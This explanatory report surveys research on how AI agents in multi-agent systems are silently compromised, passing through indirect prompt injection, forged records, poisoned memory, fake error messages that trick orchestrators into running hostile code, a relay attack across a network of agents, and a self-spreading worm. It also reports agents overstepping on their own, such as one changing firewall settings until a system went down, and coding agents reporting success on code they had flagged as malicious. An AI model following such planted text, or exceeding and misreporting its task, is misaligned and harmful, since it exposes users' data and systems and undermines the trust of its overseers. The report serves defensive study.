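# Silent compromise in multi-agent AI systems: denial of service, data theft, phishing and lateral movement

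## What it means for one agent to be compromised without visible signs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and credentials, so it can act as well as write. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together by exchanging messages or sharing memory. Companies use these systems to answer mail, query databases, write software and handle payments, often with nobody watching each step. An agent is compromised when an attacker steers what it does. The compromise is silent when the work still looks normal to the people who could notice a problem.

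Hijacked programs are an old problem in computer security. Language models add another weakness because they can take instructions written in ordinary language from nearly anything they read, including an email, a web page, a database field or a message from another agent.

### How agents work and how they connect

The model only reads and produces text. The software around it describes the available tools, such as searching the inbox, running a query or sending a message. The model writes a structured request to use one of them, and the software executes the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Memory keeps notes from one session for use in another. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that make other systems accept the agent's requests.

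*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats the tool call as the point where security is decided, because that is where an agent's text becomes an action. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which make changes rather than only look up information.

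Agents connect in a few ways, and real systems mix them. In the most common business pattern, an orchestrator splits a task, hands the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Agents can also message each other directly, with no central coordinator. They can also share a memory, so one agent might act on a note that another wrote a week earlier, even though they never exchanged a message.

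A hypothetical company has four agents. An orchestrator takes requests from staff. A mail reader summarises what arrives in a shared inbox. A records agent turns questions into queries against the staff database. The database has an open part (names, departments) and a restricted part (salaries, identity numbers), and the agent can open the restricted part only for people authorised to see it. A notifier can send email to any address. Each morning, a human-resources manager who is authorised to see the restricted part asks the orchestrator what came in overnight and who should deal with it.

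One morning the inbox holds an email with text that an attacker wrote for the mail reader.

1. The mail reader's summary carries the genuine news and, alongside it, a request for staff records.
2. The orchestrator passes the request to the records agent.
3. The records agent checks the manager's rights, finds them in order and returns the data.
4. The notifier sends the data to an outside address.
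5. The manager reads a correct and useful summary of the post.

At the start, the attacker controls one agent, which has no access to staff records and cannot send mail. The rest of the attack depends on the other agents acting on what this agent passes to them.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built and attacked a system much like this one, with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They planted their text in an open database field instead of an email. A single planted text could steer all three agents, and of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Those models are old by late 2026, so the result shows that the attack can work but gives little idea of how often it would work on current models. The design also offered some protection, because only the orchestrator knew which other agents existed, so a hijacked worker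 had little context.

### Routes to the first agent

The email in the example is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads and the agent then follows them. The attacker needs neither an account nor access to the company's machines.

Prompt injections against AI agents are already in use. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. Prompt injections can also come from legitimate companies. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the cloud provider had been sending agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company did this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

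*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models, most of them from 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no hint of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

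Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. A real attacker knows less but can keep trying. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, even against the most resistant models. At a 0.5 percent success rate, 200 emails of that quality would yield one success on average.

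The attacker gains influence this way over one task, with whatever tools the agent has at that moment. The attacker does not get the credentials, and usually sees nothing unless the agent sends something out. The influence tends to end with the session.

A malicious tool works differently because it needs no cooperation from the model. In 2025 someone published a fake connector for the email service Postmark on npm, a public registry of software packages. Postmark, which had nothing to do with it, says that the publisher built trust over 15 versions and then added code that secretly copied emails to an external server. The connector was an MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that Koi Security, which exposed the package, believes this could be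 the first malicious MCP server found in real use. If such a tool were attached to the notifier, it would have access to every message the company sends through it. It would not influence the notifier's choices unless its output also contained instructions.

Poisoned memory lets an attacker keep influencing an agent across sessions, but the attacker needs another way to gain access and write the first false note. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, studied OpenClaw, an agent that people run through chat apps and that keeps long-term notes. They planted an invented policy rule in those notes, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. Poisoned memory was among four attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces all four to the same flaw.

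A tampered model carries the hostile behaviour in its own parameters, where it stays inactive until a trigger appears. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists two such backdoor techniques with success rates at or near 100 percent, measured on models the researchers had already tampered with. The hard part for an attacker is getting a company to adopt the model and then getting the trigger into its input. If the company does adopt it, the backdoor reaches every agent that runs the model and survives a memory wipe. However, the attacker has to choose the behaviour in advance.

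The last route is an agent that the attacker owns outright. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a household system in which an untrusted search agent broadcast a request to unlock the front door, and the smart-lock agent opened it. The attacker can adapt such an agent's messages as the conversation goes on, but has no inside credentials and succeeds only if an inside agent accepts them. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk grows when companies let their agents form teams with strangers' agents on the fly, but it is a position paper that sets out plausible attacks and does not measure them.

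### Silent to whom?

The user, the reviewer and the security team might each catch the attack on the mail reader. The user (here the manager) sees the final answer. The reviewer reads transcripts of the agents' messages and tool calls. The security team watches telemetry, meaning records of logins, network traffic, tool calls and resource use. A compromise is fully silent only if all three see nothing clearly out of the ordinary, and many real attacks don't meet that standard.

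ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's research mode that OpenAI has since fixed. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how an email could make the assistant send out a user's Gmail data during an ordinary task, with no click from the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* explains that the theft was invisible to the customer's defences because the data left from OpenAI's own servers. Deng and colleagues produced nearly the opposite pattern with OpenClaw, where a chain of steps, each harmless alone, drove the machine's resource use to its limit.

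| Case | User | Reviewer | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition scenario in Dziemian and colleagues: the agent marks an urgent contract email as read | Sees a normal summary with that email missing | Can see the act in the tool log | Sees a routine mailbox action |
| Fake Postmark connector | Sees the email go out as asked | Sees a normal request to send | Can find the extra recipient in mail logs |
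| ShadowLeak, from Radware | Sees an ordinary task | Could see the outgoing request, given a full record | Sees nothing on the company's network |
| Resource exhaustion in Deng and colleagues | May notice the service slow down | Sees steps that look harmless one by one | Sees resource use hit its ceiling |

Some of these cells are inferences from how each attack works, because nobody compared all three observers on the same incident. The mail-log entry has firmer support, because The Stack's *postmark mcp dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reports that Postmark told affected users to check their email logs for suspicious activity.

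Even with skilled people trying to hide the attack, a large share of successful hijackings in the competition left some sign in the agent's answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the planted action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53 percent of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the answer passed the check in about 24 percent of successful hijackings.

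The reviewer's position is weaker than the table suggests. Dziemian and colleagues consider tool logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. When there are several agents, the record is also split between them. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe interfaces in which each agent's screen lists only its own tool calls and no screen shows the whole chain. A generative model drafted their catalogue of threats and an expert then reviewed it, so it lists things to check for, not recorded incidents. In the four-agent company, a reviewer who opens only the records agent's transcript finds a permitted query made on behalf of a permitted user.

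### The confused deputy

The records agent checked permissions and allowed the query, and the data left even though the attacker had no permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without the authority to do something tricks a program with legitimate authority into doing it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the name. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own system directory, so the operating system let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing data.

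Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. He attributed the problem to the compiler having two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that opens a resource for a user when the agent is allowed to access it but the user is not. For example, an employee who may not see the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, supplies the list.

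A check against *R* would stop that employee but not the attack on the mail reader, because there the user is the manager, and (manager, staff records) is in *R*. Naik and colleagues got past access control this way, by waiting for a privileged user to make an innocent request. The agents carried out the wishes of an email's sender, whom the check did not cover.

Surapani and colleagues make the gap precise by separating the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where content came from and where it can flow. An inbox belongs in both, because it is a resource that an agent may read and a source of text from strangers. On their account, a sound decision about a tool call needs both records to establish what authority is available and whether it may be used in response to the content that prompted the call.

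In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, David C says he thinks the model can't reliably make that judgement itself. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no such division between instructions and data and only predicts what comes next in a stream of text. He therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the problem.

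Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found evidence inside models that they can mistake a tool's text for a user's. Software tags each stretch of text with its source, such as the user or a tool. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise these tags, using identical passages in which only the tag differed. When they tested text that sounded like a user but carried the tool tag, the probes in one model rated it 87.6 percent user and 9.3 percent tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes measured the least confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most.

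Training helps. The competition's seventeenfold spread between models seems to come more from model family and training recipe than from general capability. But no model there reached zero, and a model that is rarely confused offers a much weaker guarantee than a parameterised query. The problem is worse when several agents work in sequence. Models generally aren't trained to question the authority behind a prompt, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, and the next agent tends to treat the request as sanctioned.

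### Agents that overstep with no attacker

Some agents do damage without anyone steering them into it. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which OpenClaw was asked for a basic security diagnosis, then changed firewall settings and restarted services until the system was unreachable. Each step made sense on its own, and no hostile text was involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also describes orphaned agents, which keep working after the supervisor that launched them has shut down.

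An unexpected firewall change looks much the same to a security team whether an attacker caused it or the agent overstepped its task on its own, but the two cases call for different responses. After an attack, the company has to find the source, check which other agents read it and replace any credentials that may have leaked. An overstep involves no intruder, so the useful changes are narrower permissions and clearer task limits.

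The most direct way to tell the two apart is to trace what prompted the action, then rerun the task without any outside content that asked for it. The task should be rerun several times because a model can act differently on identical input. If the action disappears, the content probably caused it. This method can fail, since a malicious tool leaves no planted text to find, and a false memory may have entered weeks before the incident. Ko and colleagues point out that when agents belong to different companies, each company keeps its own logs, and the original instruction may be in a record that the investigators have no right to open.

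## Why agents carry out a compromised colleague's requests

In the four-agent company, the attack succeeded because three agents acted on what a colleague passed to them. It didn't require any of the three to malfunction, because companies connect agents so that one can act on what another reports.

### How a colleague's message becomes a task

A colleague's message joins everything else in the model's context, the text that the software assembles before each call to the model. The orchestrator's context holds its operating instructions, the manager's request, the plan so far and the results of earlier steps. In a typical design, the mail reader's summary travels like this:

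1. The orchestrator writes a request to the mail reader, in the same structured form it would use for a search or a database query.
2. The software starts the mail reader with that request. The mail reader opens the inbox and writes a summary.
3. The software copies the summary into the orchestrator's context, usually as the result of a tool call. The emails themselves stay behind.
4. The model reads the longer context and writes the next step. If the summary mentions an outstanding request for staff records, handing that request to the records agent is an obvious way to continue.
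5. The software gives the orchestrator's instruction to the records agent, in the place where a user's request would normally go.

The attacker's text started in a stranger's email, reached the orchestrator as a colleague's finding, and then reached the records agent as an assignment. The records agent never sees the email, so it cannot directly tell where the assignment originated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which trust flows from the top down and sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently. The arrangement is practical because a sub-agent that checked every assignment would need to know much of what the orchestrator knows, and delegation is meant to make that unnecessary.

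Workers also send reports up to the orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes between data and metadata. Data is the content that somebody wanted, such as the text of a file. Metadata is information about how the work is going, including error messages and progress reports, and the orchestrator uses it to decide which agent to call next. If a worker reports that a file won't open, a useful orchestrator looks for another way to open it, and the worker is often the only agent that has touched the file. But data and metadata both arrive as ordinary text, so someone who controls the contents of the file can write something that looks like an error message about it.

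Models also give a message more weight when it arrives as a tool result than when it comes from a peer agent. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, gave models an identical false report through both routes. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85 percent) when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46 percent) when it arrived as a message from a peer. In a related comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected the false content every time a peer sent it, but adopted it from a sub-agent. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found inside models, although here the software had labelled the source correctly.

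### A false error message that redirects the whole system

Triedman and colleagues built an attack that exploits the orchestrator's reliance on error reports. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with four models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash).

The user asks for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page. In most of the set-ups, the page leads the agents to download a file containing a fake error message, according to which the file will open only if run as a program. The worker relays the error to the orchestrator, which is still trying to finish the user's job and tells the code-running agent to run the file. Running the file opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine.

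Across the frameworks and types of orchestrator, the reported average success rate was 45 to 64 percent. A plain average of the per-model rates in the same table comes out higher, at 49 to 77 percent, so the summary figures are rough. The comparison with a direct request is more informative. The researchers also had a user ask outright for the hostile code to run:

| Model | Refused the direct request | Ran the code on direct request | Ran the code in the web-page attack, by set-up |
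|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

The GPT results are strong evidence that the multi-agent arrangement defeated a safeguard, because GPT-4o never ran the code when a user asked for it but ran it in most of the web-page attacks. The Gemini results provide little evidence either way, since those models never refused the user's request. Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1 percent of runs against these systems, which suggests that the agents were fairly good at ignoring orders from a stranger but much worse at ignoring a plausible obstacle to their task.

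Success rates varied widely with the set-up. MetaGPT with GPT-4o ran the hostile code in 90 percent of the web-page attacks but in only 8 percent of those that used a local file. In AutoGen, putting the false error and the code on one page cut the average success rate to about 20 percent. In CrewAI, a variant of the attack that collected personal data and sent it out worked in 3 to 65 percent of runs, depending on the models and on whether the attack started from a file or a web page.

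In some runs, an agent recognised that code might be unsafe, but the system went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The agent responsible for reading files then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and made a dummy file to practise reading it safely. It then noticed that the dummy wasn't what the user wanted, went back to the real file and ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

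Refusals failed in these runs because an agent could decline only its own step. The orchestrator treats a refusal like any other sign that the task is unfinished, and its job is to finish tasks. Nothing in these runs reliably stopped the whole system when one agent objected. Some models also refuse a harmful command from a user or a document but carry out the same command when another agent sends it.

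### When one of the agents is hostile

Triedman and colleagues assumed that the agents were honest and the content was hostile. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead put the attacker inside the team by rewriting an agent's standing instructions. They built teams of four agents for each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, and tested ten models, all now old, on AutoGen and CrewAI, with 50 cases per attack.

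A single compromised agent that returned false, arbitrary or missing results succeeded in 20 to 70 percent of the AutoGen cases, depending on the model and on how the agents took turns. This rate mostly doesn't measure hijacking, because the benchmark also counts an attack as a success if the team fails to finish its task. A team can fail simply because a worker it depends on does bad work.

Two colluding agents succeeded less often. The paper's text gives a success rate of 2 to 16 percent, while its detailed AutoGen results range from 0 to 34 percent. In many failed attempts, only one colluder did its part. At least one of the two used its attack tool in 10 to 48 percent of cases. Because these agents already had hostile instructions, their tool use shows what a compromised agent can do with its own tools, not that it recruited another agent.

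In an appendix, Kavathekar and colleagues tested whether a hostile agent could influence its colleagues through persuasive language alone. It failed in every field, with every model and in every arrangement. By contrast, user requests that falsely claimed somebody in authority had approved the action succeeded in 82 percent of cases on average in one AutoGen arrangement. The comparison is imperfect because the false claim came in the user's message, where a model normally receives its instructions, but the results suggest that apparent authority influenced these agents more than argument did.

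A compromised agent can sometimes persuade others by argument. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a run with Gemini 3 Flash in which agents in a star-shaped network discussed which tool would send a text message. An attacker argued for the wrong one, and the hub was the first honest agent to adopt the attacker's answer. One run can't show how often this happens, but misleading the hub is especially harmful because its messages reach every other agent.

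Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured attacks on the messages between agents more directly. Their test system used six agents to analyse financial documents: an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The agents' instructions told them to reject unauthorised requests. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

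Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time. Hiding instructions in a compromised agent's reply worked most often, at 36 percent. Replies that imitated system messages succeeded 34 percent of the time, and replies long enough to crowd out the receiver's own instructions succeeded 28 percent of the time. Attempts to make an agent request work outside the normal chain of delegation succeeded 26 percent of the time.

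Cascading attacks, which target how the orchestrator coordinates the other agents, succeeded 28 percent of the time. They made the orchestrator send work to an unsuitable agent, corrupted the combined result, or kept a compromised job from ending.

These rates are probably high, because Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest success rate of the three for each type of attack. They also wrote 50 attack texts per type and revised the ones that failed early on. In the same test, instructions hidden in the output of ordinary tools succeeded 43 percent of the time, more often than instructions in colleagues' messages. So a colleague's message is a weak point, but this experiment doesn't support the idea that it is always the weakest one.

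### Newer models resist commands and still accept false records

The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better against plain commands. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replayed reported agent incidents on five models. In the main runs, 51 replications did not reproduce the reported harm. Where older or weaker models could still produce it, newer models have probably stopped making that mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, identified the injected requests as attacks and refused them in replays of EchoLeak, a data-theft attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and of a data leak through a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub. Other replications may have failed because incident reports often give little detail about the session before the harmful command, so that part had to be guessed.

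Wang and Mannby found the same resistance in two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code used Opus 5 as orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as its sub-agent, while Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol as orchestrator and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra as its sub-agent. These models are recent, though not the newest. The agents had to answer 180 questions about invented facts by searching a folder where the researchers had planted forgeries beside the genuine record. Explicit instructions to the agent reading the files failed everywhere the researchers tested them.

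Forged records that gave no instruction, by contrast, often misled the orchestrator when a weaker sub-agent read them for it. Each forgery had two visible flaws. It was dated before the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. When Opus 5 searched the folder itself, a set of several forgeries misled it once in 180 trials. When it relied on Haiku 4.5's report, it gave the attacker's answer 75 times. In Codex, a forged note signed by a senior archivist caused no errors when the orchestrator read it directly and 44 when the cheaper sub-agent read it. With a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, the same attacks misled Claude Code in none of 180 trials and Codex in one.

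Haiku 4.5 thus refused the commands in the replayed incidents but still passed on forged records. Its reports to Opus 5, the orchestrator, help to explain the damage. When Opus 5 opened the forged file itself, it pointed out the missing reference information in all 180 trials. When it delegated to Haiku 4.5, the report included that warning in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 went wrong in 21 of those 96 trials and in 54 of the 84 without the warning. It also took about half as many steps when it delegated, which may mean that it checked less. Wang and Mannby rightly call this a hypothesis, because delegation changed both the number of steps and what the orchestrator read. For the archivist's note, a missing warning did not predict errors.

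The paper's title overstates the case. A different forgery, a notice of correction, misled the Codex orchestrator in 172 of 180 trials when it read the folder alone. Without the two flaws, the notice misled nearly every reader in every arrangement. Delegation was most clearly harmful when the orchestrator would have caught the forgery but the sub-agent did not. The attack also failed in a code repository, where a quick search could settle the question. The harm throughout was a wrong answer, which is quite different from sending out staff records.

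A further experiment shows that even a strong orchestrator can rarely catch a worker's error from its report alone. Five models combined a worker's conclusions without seeing the worker's source. When an attacker had misled the worker, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials, since they had no way to find out that the report was false. When they could see the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the attacker misled the workers as often as before.

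Access to evidence also explains why, across 18 models, those that best resisted peers' assertions tended to be the easiest to mislead with forged documents. Models that rely on evidence resist unsupported claims but can be misled by false evidence. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never abandoned a correct answer because a peer merely asserted a different one, but a forged document changed their answers in 91 to 100 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 28 percent of trials after a peer's assertion and in 26 percent after a forged document.

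Disagreement from another sub-agent does not reliably stop an orchestrator from acting on a risky response. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested 16 combinations of an orchestrator model and a harness, the software that runs the agents. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, such as following a malicious web page. The orchestrator could change files only through a sub-agent it authorised. In runs where another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72 percent of cases on average, with a range of 48 to 100 percent.

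That figure covers only the runs that included contradicting evidence. When orchestrators could consult as many sub-agents as they liked, 73 percent of tasks contained no evidence contradicting any response. Acting on a risky response did not always lead to harm. Kimi K2.6 acted on the risky response in every contradicted case, yet had one of the lowest scores for final harm. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of experts.

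The labels showing orchestrators which model family each sub-agent supposedly belonged to made a large difference. When Mao and colleagues reversed the labels for the orchestrator's own family and other families, the orchestrator obtained the risky response in 75 percent of tasks, up from 26 percent. The timing of corrections also mattered. Once all four sub-agents had answered, the risk still spread in 13 percent of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 57 percent if it did so afterward.

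### What it costs to make agents check each other

If misplaced trust causes these failures, an obvious remedy is to make agents more suspicious. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured the cost of suspicion in a game where agents earn coins as a team and pay to verify a teammate's work. The study tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 percent once a teammate proved reliable.

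This was a good strategy in the game. In the scenarios with setbacks, the agent that formed trust fastest and committed to decisions always won, and the agent that never formed trust always lost. Indecision, which the game penalised, caused 99 percent of the distrustful agent's deaths. A game with a smaller penalty for delay and a larger one for betrayal would presumably favour more checking. A patient attacker can exploit the habit this game rewards by letting a compromised agent do honest work until its colleagues stop checking it.

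Agents can also suspect the wrong teammates. After the teammate made an error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro concentrated their checks on that teammate, while Claude Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team again, including agents that had never made an error. Checking everyone wastes a lot of effort if only one agent is compromised, but it makes sense if the compromise may have spread.

Mao and colleagues found that, with the model MiniMax-M3 in a harness called OpenCode, requiring a check before any change to the files raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. Six of eight measures of vulnerability improved. In OpenClaw, the same rule raised the time from 285 to 370 seconds, and six of the eight measures got worse. The orchestrator had received a safer response in only 20 percent of tasks in OpenClaw, compared with 66 percent in OpenCode, so the check often had little information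 to use.

Forms of wariness that take less work can succeed when the evidence is accessible. In one of Wang and Mannby's tests, the forgeries misled the system in 15 of 40 trials. A checker told only that the files might be unreliable cut this to 1 in 40, and one that made the sub-agent quote the original record cut it to 3 in 40. The difference between the two is too small to show which works better. Telling the orchestrator to read the record itself reduced the errors to zero, but it then had to redo some of the work it had delegated.

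## How control spreads to other agents, accounts and machines

When an agent acts on a message from a compromised agent, the attacker gains one action. Attackers usually want more, and the next stage is lateral movement, which means spreading from the first compromised account or machine to others inside the system. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, intruders usually explore the network to find their target, then move through several machines and accounts to reach it.

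### Moving through a network and moving between agents

In an ordinary network, an intruder can move to another machine by exploiting a software flaw in it or by logging in with a stolen password or key. Logging in is often harder to notice, because the intruder uses the same tools as the company's own administrators. MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Services* explains that many companies manage logins centrally, so a single account can give the intruder access to many machines and cloud services. The intruder then acts as that user.

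Each of these logins normally leaves a record of the account, the machine and the time, so a security team can ask why an accountant's account opened a software server at three in the morning. Even so, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Companies found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of investigations.

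Control may spread from one agent to another without a break-in. In the attack on the four-agent company, the login record would show the records agent using its own account at the usual time of day.

*The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, finds the same gap in Agent2Agent, a Google protocol for messages between agents. The protocol verifies which agent is making a request but not why, so a compromised agent can make requests of its peers under its own valid identity. The paper works through an invented example of fraud and does not measure how often such requests succeed.

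The attacker also gains less from a message, which typically gets one task done, than from a stolen login, which gives control of an account until someone revokes it. For lasting control, the attacker needs something that persists, such as text in a memory or file, or a copied credential. Both routes have close counterparts in ordinary networks, where the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists tainted shared content and stolen authentication material among the standard techniques of lateral movement. A message between agents most closely resembles an email that an intruder sends to employees from a colleague's hijacked account.

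### Messages and delegated tasks

In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, follow a request through a commercial product, Amazon Bedrock Agents. They used a demonstration application in which a supervisor agent delegates to three others, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chat window.

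The researchers first got the supervisor to describe roughly what the other agents did. They then had it pass a request, word for word, to the solar-panel agent, which opened a support ticket asking for a refund and free credits. The ticket tool was meant only for panel faults that the agent could not resolve automatically. This shows that an outsider's request can reach a tool behind the supervisor through delegation, but the researchers gave no success rate. They had left Bedrock's filter against prompt attacks switched off, and switching it on stopped every attack. They found no flaw in Bedrock.

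Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a much larger system, an internal platform with more than 100 always-on agents. Each agent works for a human principal and runs on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer wakes it every few minutes. The agents post in a forum, message each other, schedule meetings, exchange currency and trade goods. They had weeks of shared history by the time of the tests. The platform's basic protections limited how often agents could post and use tools, and restricted the tools of agents with poor reputations.

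The researchers sent one agent a message that presented the attack as a relay game. The instructions were to send back private data from its principal's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. Each picked the next target itself, so nobody had planned the path. After six hops the message returned to the first agent and went round again. It circulated for more than twelve minutes, using computing that the victims' principals paid for, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

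The six-out-of-six result is striking, but the group was small and Microsoft's account describes a single run. The platform also had several models, with no separate rate for each, so it is hard to tell how far the message would have travelled among the other agents.

Another test on the platform was closer to ordinary lateral movement, and Microsoft Research makes the same comparison. The attacker wanted private details held by a target agent but never contacted it. Instead, the attacker gave an intermediary agent the made-up role of helping the target settle in and asked it to report back. From this short instruction, the intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the target disclosed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, which the intermediary relayed to the attacker.

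The intermediary's principal knew nothing about it. The target's transcript contained no trace of the attacker, because the intermediary had written the questions in its own words. Only someone who could follow messages across the whole network would have seen where the request began.

### Shared memory and files

A false note in a shared store can reach every agent that reads it, whereas a message reaches one agent at a time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) divides such an attack into two stages. First, an agent writes a dormant rule into lasting memory. Later, an email or document leads an agent to retrieve the rule and act on it. The two texts can come from different people, and each looks less suspicious alone than both would together. Replacing the model doesn't remove the rule, because it is stored in the memory.

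Matsuoka reviews several experiments on this route. In one, AgentPoison, researchers planted false records in the memory or reference library of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. The attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average, although fewer than one record in a thousand was false. Ordinary performance fell by less than 1 percent, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Each agent read from its own store of records. If a whole team shared one store, the false records should reach every agent, but AgentPoison did not measure that.

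An earlier experiment, Morris II, spread hostile instructions through stored email and new messages. An email assistant saved an incoming message, retrieved it later while drafting other mail, and copied the instructions into what it wrote. Over a chain of 20 hops, the text copied itself and did its harm nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64 percent of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and the researchers built the email system themselves. The hostile text also depended on the assistant continuing to retrieve it, which would not be a limit for text in a file that an agent reads at every start.

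### AgentWorm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one host to the next without further help from its author. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, built one out of ordinary language for OpenClaw, the chat-app agent in which Deng and colleagues had planted a false policy rule. OpenClaw loads several text files into the model's instructions at the start of every session, and the agent can edit those files itself. The worm works in three steps:

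1. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat channel to add text to its start-up file.
2. When the second agent next starts, OpenClaw loads the file, and the agent carries out the attacker's task as part of its normal routine.
3. A further rule in the file tells the agent to pass the worm on when it replies or uses a tool in a shared channel.

The text arrived through a web page, a direct message or a skill, which is an add-on package from OpenClaw's marketplace. The attacker's task was to collect information about the machine, waste computing power or fetch further instructions from a website. Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of route and task 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials. The infected agent could make up to three attempts at each target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if all three steps worked.

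| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
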